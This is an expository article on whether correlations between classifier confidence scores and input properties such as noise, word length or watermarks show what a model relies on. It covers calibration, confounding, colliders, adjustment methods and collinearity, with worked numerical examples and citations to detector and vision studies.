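# Classifier confidence scores as evidence of which input properties a model relies on

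## Confidence scores, input properties and what reliance means

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a scan as healthy or diseased, or an essay as human-written or machine-written. Most classifiers also return a probability with the class, which researchers use both to decide how far to trust an answer and to study which properties of the input affect the model. They run the classifier over many inputs, measure a property of each one, such as noise, contrast, length or complexity, and look for a correlation between the property and the probability. If the probability falls as images get noisier, they may conclude that the classifier responds to noise. This method takes little effort, but its results are easy to misread because the probability and a property can rise and fall together even when the classifier does not use the property.

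### From logits to scores

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For $k$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, as Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, sets it out, the probability of class $i$ given input $x$ is

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(z_j)}.$$

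The exponential makes every number positive and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a network has the classes cat, dog and fox, and a photograph produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts cat, and its *confidence score* is 0.66, the probability of its predicted class. A *class score* is the probability of one named class, whether or not the network predicts it, so the dog score for this photograph is 0.24.

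Now suppose someone darkens the photograph and the logits become 1.0, 2.0 and 0.1. The prediction changes to dog and the cat score drops from 0.66 to 0.24, but the confidence score is still 0.66. A researcher who recorded only confidence would find no effect of darkening. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) uses separate notation for the two quantities, $p_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$ and $c(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$ for confidence, but in ordinary usage "the model's confidence" can mean either. The two are easiest to confuse in two-class models. For example, a detector of AI-written text typically returns the probability that a text is machine-written, which is a class score, so an output of 0.03 means 97% confidence that a human wrote it.

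Which score to record depends on the kind of property. A *cue* moves the score towards one particular class. For example, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) found that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, so the natural score to record is the one for "pedestrian". A *degradation*, such as heavy blur, removes evidence and makes any class harder to recognise, so confidence is the more natural choice.

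### Calibration

Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but nothing in the formula forces them to match how often the network is right. *Calibration* is that match. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: if the network is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence score, they define perfect calibration as

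$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

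If a classifier makes 60 predictions with mean confidence 0.95 and gets 54 right, it is overconfident by 0.05 in that bin. If it makes another 40 with mean confidence 0.70 and gets 30 right, it is underconfident by 0.05 in that bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.05. Without binning, the two errors would mostly cancel, since overall mean confidence is 0.85 and overall accuracy is 0.84. Real networks often err in one direction. For example, an image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 0.924 on 1,000 images.

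ECE covers only the predicted class, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) points out, so a low ECE does not guarantee that the other class scores are calibrated. Calibration also does not show which input properties a model responds to. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the overall frequency of the positive class for every input. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but no property of the input affects its score.

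### The correlational procedure

Researchers usually start with a property they suspect matters. They measure it on every input, record the model's score on the same inputs, and then compute and interpret a correlation coefficient.

Measuring an input property involves choices, because a property such as complexity has no single measure. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) uses two stand-ins for complexity, the length of an image file after JPEG compression and the average difference between neighbouring pixels, and reverses the sign of both so that larger values mean simpler images. The paper correlates them with the probability density that a model assigns to an image, whereas a study of classifiers would use confidence, but the measuring step is the same. A reader who missed the reversed sign would draw the opposite conclusion from the correlation coefficient.

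Two coefficients dominate. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one. For property values $x_i$ and scores $s_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{s}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}.$$

Spearman's coefficient replaces each value with its rank before applying the same formula, so it measures how consistently the score rises or falls as the property increases, whether along a line or a curve. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a critique of how medical researchers use correlations, show simulated data in which one variable always rises with the other, but along a curve, and Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78. They also warn that one or two odd measurements can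 change Pearson's coefficient severely, and that a wider range of measurements generally produces a higher correlation. The effect of range also applies to classifiers. If contrast varies a lot in a set of photographs and noise hardly varies, contrast may have the larger coefficient even if the model is more sensitive to noise.

Spearman's coefficient is often the better choice because researchers seldom have reason to expect a linear relationship. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) gives this reason for using it. The same study computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole source images, keeping the three degraded versions of each image together. Versions of one image resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

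In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) applied this whole procedure to AI-text detectors. They collected 642 abstracts of academic papers from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had a language model rewrite each one in three ways. They ran every version through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, which each return a score between 0 and 1. The properties they measured included the share of words with at least ten characters and the share of words on a standard list of academic vocabulary. For the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, these two properties had Spearman correlations of roughly 0.30 to 0.35 with both detectors' scores. The share of words containing digits had a weak negative correlation. Because longer texts might have both more academic words and higher scores, the researchers also adjusted for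 length, and the two positive correlations remained, at 0.26 to 0.34.

These correlations are moderate and come from a pool of originals and machine rewrites, with four texts derived from each abstract. They may not hold for purely human writing. The caution about related versions of one image also applies to related versions of one abstract.

Some researchers replace the single coefficient with a regression, which relates the score to several properties at once. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, did this with about 60,000 Reddit posts and a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. Shorter posts got higher scores, and so did posts with low perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict their words easily. Mean word length had no detectable association with the score, whereas Karr and colleagues found that long words went with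 higher scores. The two studies used different detectors, texts and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that "AI detectors respond to long words" would be too broad a conclusion from either.

### Why researchers use it

Correlating confidence scores with input properties is attractive partly because outsiders can do it using only a model's outputs. Chambers and Kelley observe that a detector returns just a label and a probability, and that the owners of large proprietary models rarely release their training data, which makes it hard to know what the detector relies on. But outsiders can also edit inputs and see how the score changes without access to the model's internals. The system that Li and colleagues built does this for any vision model that assigns scores to images.

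A stronger reason is that a correlation takes less work than an editing study. It needs one pass over existing inputs, whereas an editing study must produce new inputs and check that each edit changed the intended property and nothing else.

The method is easiest to justify when researchers can't edit the input to change only the property they are studying. For example, a researcher can look up the age of the patient in a chest X-ray but can't retake the X-ray with the patient twenty years older, and a synthetic version may differ in other ways besides age. In such cases, a correlation may be the only evidence available. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) notes that other sciences often use correlational analyses, even though researchers who study the insides of neural networks tend to demand causal tests.

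### Reliance and the average effect

A model *relies* on a property if changing that property, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the model's output. A table of natural inputs (inputs as collected, without edits) doesn't directly show whether a model relies on a property, because reliance depends on what would happen if an input were changed.

The gap shows up clearly in symbols. Let $W$ be 1 for inputs that have some property and 0 for inputs that lack it, and let $S$ be the model's score. From natural inputs, a researcher can estimate the difference in mean score:

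$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid W = 1] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid W = 0].$$

The *average effect* of the property is

$$\mathbb{E}[S(1) - S(0)],$$

where $S(1)$ is the score an input would get with the property and $S(0)$ is the score that same input would get without it. The difference in means compares two different groups of inputs. The average effect compares each input with itself.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) compares these two quantities for reward models, which grade the responses of language models. If the negative responses in a dataset also tend to have more typos, the difference in mean reward between positive and negative responses will include the effect of the typos. The difference can therefore be large even for a reward model that is completely insensitive to sentiment. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two formulas define different quantities and a larger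 sample only makes the estimate of the wrong one more precise.

A correlation coefficient has the same problem. For a property that is either present or absent, Pearson's coefficient only rescales the difference in mean score between inputs with and without the property. It equals that difference multiplied by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and divided by the standard deviation of the scores, where $q$ is the fraction of inputs that have the property.

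To estimate the average effect directly, a researcher needs *counterfactual pairs*, each consisting of an original input and an edited version that ideally differs in only one property. The *score shift* is the edited version's score minus the original's. When every edit adds the property, the mean shift estimates the effect of adding it to similar inputs.

A model can rely on a property on every input even though the property's average effect is zero. This happens if the property raises the score on half the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. Reber and colleagues also define the effect separately for inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, and find that the two effects can differ substantially.

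The other complication is that some properties are hard to change "with the rest of the input held fixed". Nobody can lengthen a text without adding words, and the added words change other properties too. Karr and colleagues passed their texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and Pangram's mean scores on the recent abstracts fell to between 0.03 and 0.04. Across the whole set of texts, the share of long words fell from 0.184 to 0.138, which is consistent with the correlation, but academic vocabulary and lexical diversity also fell, and the average text grew from 180 words to 229. The detector plainly responded to something in the rewriting, and the drop in long words is only one of many possible causes.

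### Three claims that papers run together

*Association*, *reliance* and *internal use* are different claims about a detector, and each needs different evidence. For long words, association means that texts with more of them get higher scores. Reliance means that replacing short words with long ones, and changing nothing else, would raise a text's score. Internal use means that the detector has some internal state that tracks word length, and that its later computations use that state.

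Researchers easily go from reporting an association to claiming reliance. Karr and colleagues introduce their results by calling the detectors "sensitive to stylistic cues", which most readers will take as a claim about reliance, but they later say, more accurately, that their correlations don't establish causal effects. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the same habit in research on the internals of language models, where authors often report associational evidence in causal language. They argue that a correlation between A and B doesn't establish whether changing A changes B.

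A classifier that relies on a property may not use an internal representation of that property. Blur, for example, might lower a classifier's confidence simply by removing the edges it needs, even if no internal state tracks blur. A network may also carry information that it never uses. Researchers test what information a network carries with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but that it may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in the decision. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, likewise distinguishes between internal states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that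 the system actually uses.

Even changing a model's internal features directly may not establish what the model relies on. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, point out that researchers who change an internal feature and see the behaviour change may have moved the feature far outside the range it takes on natural inputs, where the effect needn't reflect the model's own computation. They propose testing the feature at values it takes on real inputs, for example by copying its value from an input that produces a behaviour into the model's run on a matched input that doesn't.

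## What a correlation can and cannot establish in theory

A property can correlate with a classifier's score even though the model doesn't rely on it, and a model can rely on a property that doesn't correlate with its score. Invented examples show most clearly how this happens, because we know the true effect in advance.

### Correlation without reliance

Suppose a model tells cats from dogs by ear shape alone. Its confidence is 0.70 on every cat and 0.90 on every dog. The dataset has the same number of cat and dog photos, but people tend to photograph cats indoors in dim light, where cameras produce more noise. As a result, 80% of the cat photos are noisy, compared with 20% of the dog photos.

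Four in five of the noisy photos show cats, so their mean confidence is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.74. Four in five of the clean photos show dogs, so their mean is 0.86. Noisy photos make up half the dataset and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives a correlation of

$$r = \frac{(0.74 - 0.86) \times 0.5}{0.10} = -0.60.$$

Noise does not lower the model's confidence here, although a researcher could easily take this correlation as strong evidence that it does. Noisy and clean cats both get 0.70, and noisy and clean dogs both get 0.90. Adding noise to a photo would not change the model's confidence as long as the ears stayed visible.

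A causal diagram of this example is noise ← animal → ear shape → confidence, where each arrow points from a cause to its effect. No chain of arrows leads from noise to confidence, but the kind of animal affects both, which makes it a *confounder*. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives an everyday example. Someone who watches only a car's dashboard will find that the turn indicator and the angle of the steering wheel are highly correlated. This is because the driver's intention to turn affects both, although neither affects the other.

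In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) draw a similar diagram for programs that score image quality. The image determines both the quality score and the network's prediction, but the score has no effect on the prediction. This is easy to forget when "noise" means the output of a noise-measuring program. Only the pixels can affect the classifier, and the program may measure something in them that the classifier ignores.

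Drenkow and Unberath expect quality and performance to correlate reliably only when the quality score and the network draw on the same image features. That seems slightly too strict, since different features can also vary together across images, as noise and ear shape do above. But their view helps explain one of their results. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, they compared four standard quality measures with the accuracy of three networks and found rank correlations of only about 0.01 to 0.43. A weak correlation with one measure of image damage doesn't show that a network is insensitive to damage.

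### Reliance without correlation

Suppose a model sorts images into classes A and B, with half the images in each, and a watermark raises the score for A by 0.1 on every image. Without the watermark, A images get an A score of 0.80 and B images get 0.20, so confidence in the predicted class is 0.80 on both. The watermark raises the A scores to 0.90 and 0.30, so confidence rises to 0.90 on A images and falls to 0.70 on B images. If the watermark is equally common in both classes, mean confidence is 0.80 with or without it, and the correlation between watermark and confidence is zero even though the watermark changes every score.

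The effect is visible in the score for A, which averages 0.60 with the watermark and 0.50 without it. But if half the images have the watermark, the correlation is only 0.16, because most of the variation in the score is due to class. The watermark's effects on confidence cancel only if the two classes are equally common. If 70% of the images were in class A, the watermark would raise mean confidence by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that watermarks make images easier to recognise.

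A confounder can hide an effect as well as create a false one. If the proportions in the cat and dog example are swapped, 20% of cat photos and 80% of dog photos are noisy. Suppose also that noise lowers confidence by 0.12 on every photo. The noisy photos, now mostly of dogs, would average 0.86 without the noise but average 0.74 with it. The clean photos, now mostly of cats, also average 0.74, so the correlation between noise and confidence is zero.

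A model can also use one property to correct another. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a classifier that takes two measurements. The first, $x_1$, is the true class $z$ (either −1 or 1) plus some interference $\eta$. The second, $x_2$, is the interference alone. $x_2$ can't distinguish the classes on its own, but $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a classifier that outputs $x_1 - x_2$ is always right. This classifier relies on $x_2$, because changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output. But on natural inputs the output equals $z$, which is unrelated to $x_2$.

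The same thing happens when the interference in the two measurements only partly matches. If it has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best classifier computes a multiple of $x_1 - (c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and

$$\text{Cov}\left(x_2,\; x_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2} x_2\right) = c s_1 s_2 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2} s_2^2 = 0.$$

The interference is Gaussian in this model, so $x_2$ is independent of the output as well as uncorrelated with it. Switching to Spearman's coefficient, or from a class score to confidence, would not reveal an association either.

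Wilming and colleagues instead define an important feature as one associated with the true class, so they count it as a mistake when an explanation method assigns any importance to $x_2$. That definition suits someone who wants to learn about the data, but the model does put weight on $x_2$, which matters to someone who wants to know what the model relies on.

A property's effect can reverse along its range. Suppose photos come in five equally common levels of brightness, and the model's confidence from darkest to brightest is 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are both zero. The correlation would be strongly positive if the dataset contained only the three darkest levels, and strongly negative if it contained only the three brightest.

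In a two-class model, confidence can follow a U-shape even when the class score follows a steady trend. If a rising share of long words pushed a text detector's machine-written score from 0.1 to 0.9, its confidence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and then rise back to 0.9. A plot of the mean score at each level of the property would show both patterns, so it is worth drawing one before computing a coefficient.

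### Cues and degradations

The watermark is a cue, whereas heavy noise is usually a degradation. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) separate the two for detectors of AI-generated images, whose score is the probability that an image is generated. They compare the mean score shift on real images with that on generated ones. A degradation pushes the scores of both kinds of image towards 0.5, so the two shifts have opposite signs and roughly cancel. A cue produces shifts that don't cancel. They call the first case a lack of robustness and the second bias.

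Some invented numbers show how each one looks:

| Change to the image | Score, real image | Score, generated image | Confidence, real image | Confidence, generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Degradation | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cue for "generated" | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

A researcher who tested only real images could not distinguish the degradation from the cue, because both raise the score to 0.35 and lower confidence to 0.65.

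A single change can also both remove evidence and add a cue. If it shifted the scores of real images by +0.25 and those of generated images by −0.05, that would fit a loss of evidence that moves both scores 0.15 towards 0.5, combined with a cue that raises both by 0.10. This reading assumes that a detector with no evidence returns 0.5. But a detector might respond only to traces of a generator and classify everything else as real. Compression that erased those traces would lower the scores of generated images and leave those of real images unchanged. By Ricker and colleagues' criterion, this counts as bias towards "real", although the compression has only removed evidence.

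Lower confidence on noisy inputs is what one should expect of a good classifier, even one that never treats noise as a sign of any class. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, prove the underlying result for two classes. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the shares of the two classes, and $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ the probability of image $x$ within each. The lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is

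$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left| P_1 p_1(x) - P_2 p_2(x) \right|.$$

Degradation can turn different originals into the same degraded image. If some of those originals favour one class and some the other, their differences partly cancel in the sum. The sum therefore cannot grow, so the lowest achievable error cannot fall. The error stays the same when no degraded image could have come from both an original that favours class 1 and one that favours class 2. For example, removing colour does not raise the error if shape alone determines the class. For added Gaussian noise, *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) similarly proves that the best achievable worst-class error rises with the noise variance.

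The mean confidence of a calibrated classifier equals its accuracy, so this result also applies to confidence. The best possible classifier for noisier versions of the same images can't be more confident on average than the best one for the originals, and will usually be less confident. Real networks are not the best possible classifiers, and Liu and colleagues note that finding the best one requires knowing how the degradation works. A fixed network could therefore become more confident on noisy images, although this would be a fault in the network.

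A classifier can lose confidence on noisy photos without detecting the noise. Suppose it chooses between two animals using three patches of a photo, each of which independently points to the right animal 90% of the time. The animal that most patches point to has a 0.999 probability of being right when all three agree and 0.90 when they split two to one. The patches agree in 73% of clean photos, so a classifier that reports these probabilities has a mean confidence of 0.972, which equals its accuracy. Now suppose noise reverses one patch in ten at random, and the classifier keeps using the same confidence values. Each patch is right only 82% of the time, all three agree in 56% of photos, and mean confidence falls to 0.955.

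Noise affects this classifier, so the classifier relies on it by the definition used here. But the effect comes from disagreement among the patches, and the classifier doesn't treat noise as evidence for cats or for dogs. The classifier also becomes overconfident because it still treats each patch as 90% reliable, and its accuracy falls to 0.914, a larger drop than the drop in its confidence.

### When a correlation does estimate an average effect

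Correlations on natural inputs can estimate an average effect if certain assumptions hold. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) sets out the standard assumptions for data in which the property was not randomly assigned.

The most demanding assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounder. Let $C$ stand for the confounders that the researcher has measured. Among inputs with the same value of $C$, whether an input has the property $W$ must be unrelated to the scores it would get with and without it. The average effect is then a weighted average of the differences within each group:

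$$\mathbb{E}[S(1) - S(0)] = \sum_c P(C=c)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid W=1, C=c] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid W=0, C=c]\Big).$$

If there are no confounders, this reduces to the difference in means, and the raw correlation is a rescaled version of the average effect. It is seldom safe to assume there are no confounders with natural inputs. Drenkow and Unberath acknowledge that image content and composition contribute to difficulty, and that other factors may confound the relation between quality and performance.

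The formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that every group contains some inputs with the property and some without. If every cat photo were noisy and every dog photo clean, there would be no clean cat photos to compare with the noisy ones. For classifiers, overlap conflicts with controlling for confounders. A classifier's score depends only on its input, so a confounder can affect the score only through something in the input, and in principle a researcher could control for all of it. But each added control leaves fewer comparisons, and once everything except the noise level is fixed, usually only one photo is left, with only one noise level.

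When researchers fit an equation instead of comparing groups, the equation must also have the right form. A straight line fitted to the brightness example has a slope of zero, so it misses the relationship. The property also needs a single meaning. If "noisy" covers both sensor grain and compression artefacts, and these affect the model differently, the estimate mixes the two effects in proportions that depend on how common each one is in the dataset.

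Finally, the researcher must not select inputs by their score. Suppose equal numbers of clean photos score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, and noise lowers each score by 0.10. A researcher who keeps only photos scoring at least 0.80 compares clean photos averaging 0.90 with noisy photos at 0.85, and finds a difference of 0.05, half the true effect. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain that such selection biases the size of an effect but does not create one where the property has none.

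That exception no longer applies if the property also influences which inputs get into the dataset. Cho gives the example of a house alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. The two are unrelated, but someone who knows that the alarm has rung and felt an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar. Now suppose a company sends photos for review if they are noisy or if the classifier's confidence is low. Half of all photos are noisy, and noise has no effect on confidence, which is 0.90 for half the photos and 0.60 for the rest. The noisy photos under review average 0.75, but the clean ones are there only because of low confidence, so they average 0.60. In the review set, noise appears to raise confidence by 0.15.

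### What adjustment repairs

When the researcher has measured the confounder, adjusting for it can remove the false correlation. *Stratification* is the simplest method. In the cat and dog example, a researcher who compares noisy and clean photos separately for each animal finds no difference for either.

*Partial correlation* does the same job with coefficients. For noise $N$, score $S$ and confounder $C$, it is

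$$r_{NS \cdot C} = \frac{r_{NS} - r_{NC}\, r_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{NC}^2)(1 - r_{SC}^2)}}.$$

The denominator would be zero in the original example because the animal completely determines the score. If confidence instead varies within each class with a standard deviation of 0.05, for reasons unrelated to noise, the correlation between noise and confidence is −0.537. With cats coded as 1 and dogs as 0, the animal has a correlation of 0.600 with noise and −0.894 with confidence. The product of those two is also −0.537, so the partial correlation is zero. In a regression of confidence on both variables, the coefficient for noise is likewise zero, and the coefficient for being a cat is −0.20.

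Regression is the most practical of these methods when there are many confounders, because stratification soon leaves too few inputs in each group. But an ordinary regression assumes that the property has the same effect in every group. In the watermark example, regressing confidence on the watermark and the class still gives the watermark a coefficient of zero, because it raises confidence by 0.10 in one class and lowers it by 0.10 in the other. Stratification would find both effects, as would a regression with an *interaction* term, which lets the watermark's effect differ between the classes.

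### What adjustment spoils

Extra controls can do harm, though researchers sometimes assume otherwise and control for everything they have measured. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show why with four simulated datasets. In each one, a straight-line fit of an outcome on an exposure has a slope of 1, and the exposure has a correlation of 0.7 with a third factor. The datasets differ in the third factor's causal role, which determines whether adjusting for it helps.

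| Role of the third factor | True total effect | Estimate without adjustment | Estimate with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mediator | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Collider | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| M-bias | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Adjusting for a variable gives the correct total effect only in the dataset where that variable is a confounder, and the summary statistics and scatter plots don't show which dataset is which.

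A *mediator* is a step through which an input property affects confidence. For example, noise may lower confidence only by destroying edges. A regression that controls for edge sharpness will then give noise a coefficient of zero. That coefficient correctly estimates the effect of noise through any other route, but noise still affects the model's confidence by destroying edges.

A *collider* is a common effect of two other factors. The length of a JPEG file, which researchers sometimes use to measure complexity, is a plausible example, since both noise and fine detail make files longer. Suppose file length $F$ is exactly noise $N$ plus detail $D$, in suitable units, that $N$ and $D$ are unrelated, and that confidence falls by 0.05 for each unit of detail and doesn't depend on noise at all. Then

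$$S = 0.90 - 0.05D = 0.90 - 0.05F + 0.05N.$$

A regression on noise alone correctly finds no effect. Adding file length as a control produces a perfect fit in which noise appears to *raise* confidence by 0.05 per unit, because among files of equal length, the noisier ones must have less detail. Controlling for a collider can even reverse the sign of a real effect. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which the true coefficient is 0.20 but the estimate is −0.19.

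In *M-bias*, the third factor shares one hidden cause with the property and another with the score, but affects neither. Suppose the type of camera affects both a photo's noise and which website publishes it, while the photo's subject affects both the website and the classifier's confidence. Controlling for the website would then make noise correlate with confidence through the camera and the subject. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues cite arguments that this pattern is very rare in its pure form.

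*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends, as a general rule, not controlling for anything determined after the treatment (here, the property under study). For photos, the order is often clear enough to apply the rule. If the property is sensor noise, the subject, lighting and camera come before it, while edge sharpness and file length come after it. The model's predicted class and whether it is correct come later still because they depend on the scores. A researcher can therefore usually control for an image's true class, but restricting the analysis to correct predictions amounts to selecting on the score. The rule is stricter than necessary, since Cinelli and colleagues give cases in which controlling for a consequence of the treatment introduces no bias, although it may make the estimate less precise.

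### Properties that nearly always occur together

Even with the right controls, a researcher can't easily separate the effects of two properties that rarely vary independently. If blurred photos in a dataset almost always have low contrast too, only the few photos with one property but not the other can show which one affects the score.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the classical formula for this problem. The two properties follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation $\rho$ and have variance 1, the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the weights. With $n$ inputs, the variance of the estimated difference between the weights is at least

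$$\text{Var}(\hat{\beta}_1 - \hat{\beta}_2) \geq \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.99, a researcher needs 100 times as many inputs as at zero correlation to estimate the difference equally well. At a correlation of exactly 1, no number of natural inputs is enough. The combined effect $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ is much easier to estimate, because the corresponding bound has $1+\rho$ in place of $1-\rho$ and so stays finite as the correlation approaches 1. The data may therefore give a good estimate of what happens when blur rises and contrast falls together, but almost no information about the effect of either alone.

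Editing inputs doesn't automatically solve the problem. Caraker and colleagues consider a researcher who sets one property to a chosen value, but whose edit leaves the other still correlated with it, at $\rho_{\text{post}}$. The researcher wants to know which property has the larger effect, when one weight is $\beta + \delta$ and the other is $\beta - \delta$. Changing the first property by one unit also moves the second by $\rho_{\text{post}}$ on average. The two possible answers therefore predict slopes that differ by only $2\delta(1-\rho_{\text{post}})$, and the number of edited samples needed is at least

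$$n \geq \left(\frac{\sigma\,(z_\alpha + z_\eta)}{2\delta\,(1-\rho_{\text{post}})}\right)^2,$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\eta$ are constants set by the error rates that the researcher will accept. If editing leaves the original correlation in place, the requirement grows as $1/(1-\rho)^2$. Going from a correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100, whereas the same step multiplies the number of natural inputs needed by only 10.

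This result assumes a linear model and Gaussian properties, and it concerns which of two effects is larger, which is harder to determine than whether either exists. The number of samples needed also depends on $\sigma^2$, the variation from everything else that affects the score. A researcher who compares each image with its own edited copy removes much of that variation and may need far fewer samples, although a strong remaining correlation would still make the two effects hard to separate. If the edit removes the correlation completely, so that $\rho_{\text{post}} = 0$, the number of samples needed no longer depends on how strongly the two properties were correlated in the original data.

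The main theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* is that when the features a model was trained on are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each trained model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete in the sense of ranking every pair. This is because equally accurate models can rely on two such features to different degrees. One training run may produce a model that relies more on blur, and another run on the same data may produce one that relies more on contrast. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging over many retrained models and reporting a tie between features that the average can't separate. Researchers can still ask which property a single finished classifier relies on, but the answer may not hold for the next version.

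## How calibration and the score's scale change the result

Even when every confounder is controlled, the size and sometimes the sign of a correlation depend on how the classifier converts evidence into a confidence score. Two classifiers can give the same answer to every input even though one's confidence scores fall as noise increases and the other's rise.

### Two observers who always agree

Suppose a signal is either +1 or −1, equally often. An observer sees only a measurement $x$, the signal plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, and has to guess the signal. For any $s$, the best guess is +1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The guess is wrong only when the noise changes the sign of the measurement, so accuracy is 0.84 when $s = 1$ and 0.69 when $s = 2$.

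An *informed observer* knows $s$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its guess is right is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2|x|/s^2)}.$$

This observer is calibrated at both noise levels, so its mean confidence equals its accuracy and falls from 0.84 to 0.69.

A *fixed observer* makes the same guesses but always computes its confidence as if $s = 1$. When $s$ is 1, its mean confidence is also 0.84. When $s$ rises to 2, more measurements land far from zero, and the fixed observer assigns these high confidence. Its mean confidence rises to about 0.885, while its accuracy falls by the same 15 points.

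If half the measurements have $s = 1$ and half have $s = 2$, the correlation between noise and confidence is about −0.49 for the informed observer and +0.15 for the fixed one. The sign depends on whether the observer allows for the noise when it turns distance from zero into a probability. This example has no confounder, so both correlations reflect real average effects, and both observers rely on noise by the definition used here. But neither observer treats noise as evidence for a class, since extra noise doesn't favour +1 or −1.

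Failing to allow for noise doesn't always reverse the sign. The three-patch classifier described earlier also kept its old confidence values when the photos got noisier, but its mean confidence still fell because noise made the patches disagree more often.

### When confidence and accuracy come apart

People behave somewhat like the fixed observer. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, counts well over 50 perception studies in which people were more confident in one condition than another but no more accurate. The most common design makes the signal both stronger and more variable, so the task gets no easier. Most studies with this design find that people become more confident anyway.

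Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) offer one explanation in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*. Based on six experiments, they argue that people are sensitive to noise in early sensory processing but blind to the noise that arises later, when they combine conflicting pieces of information.

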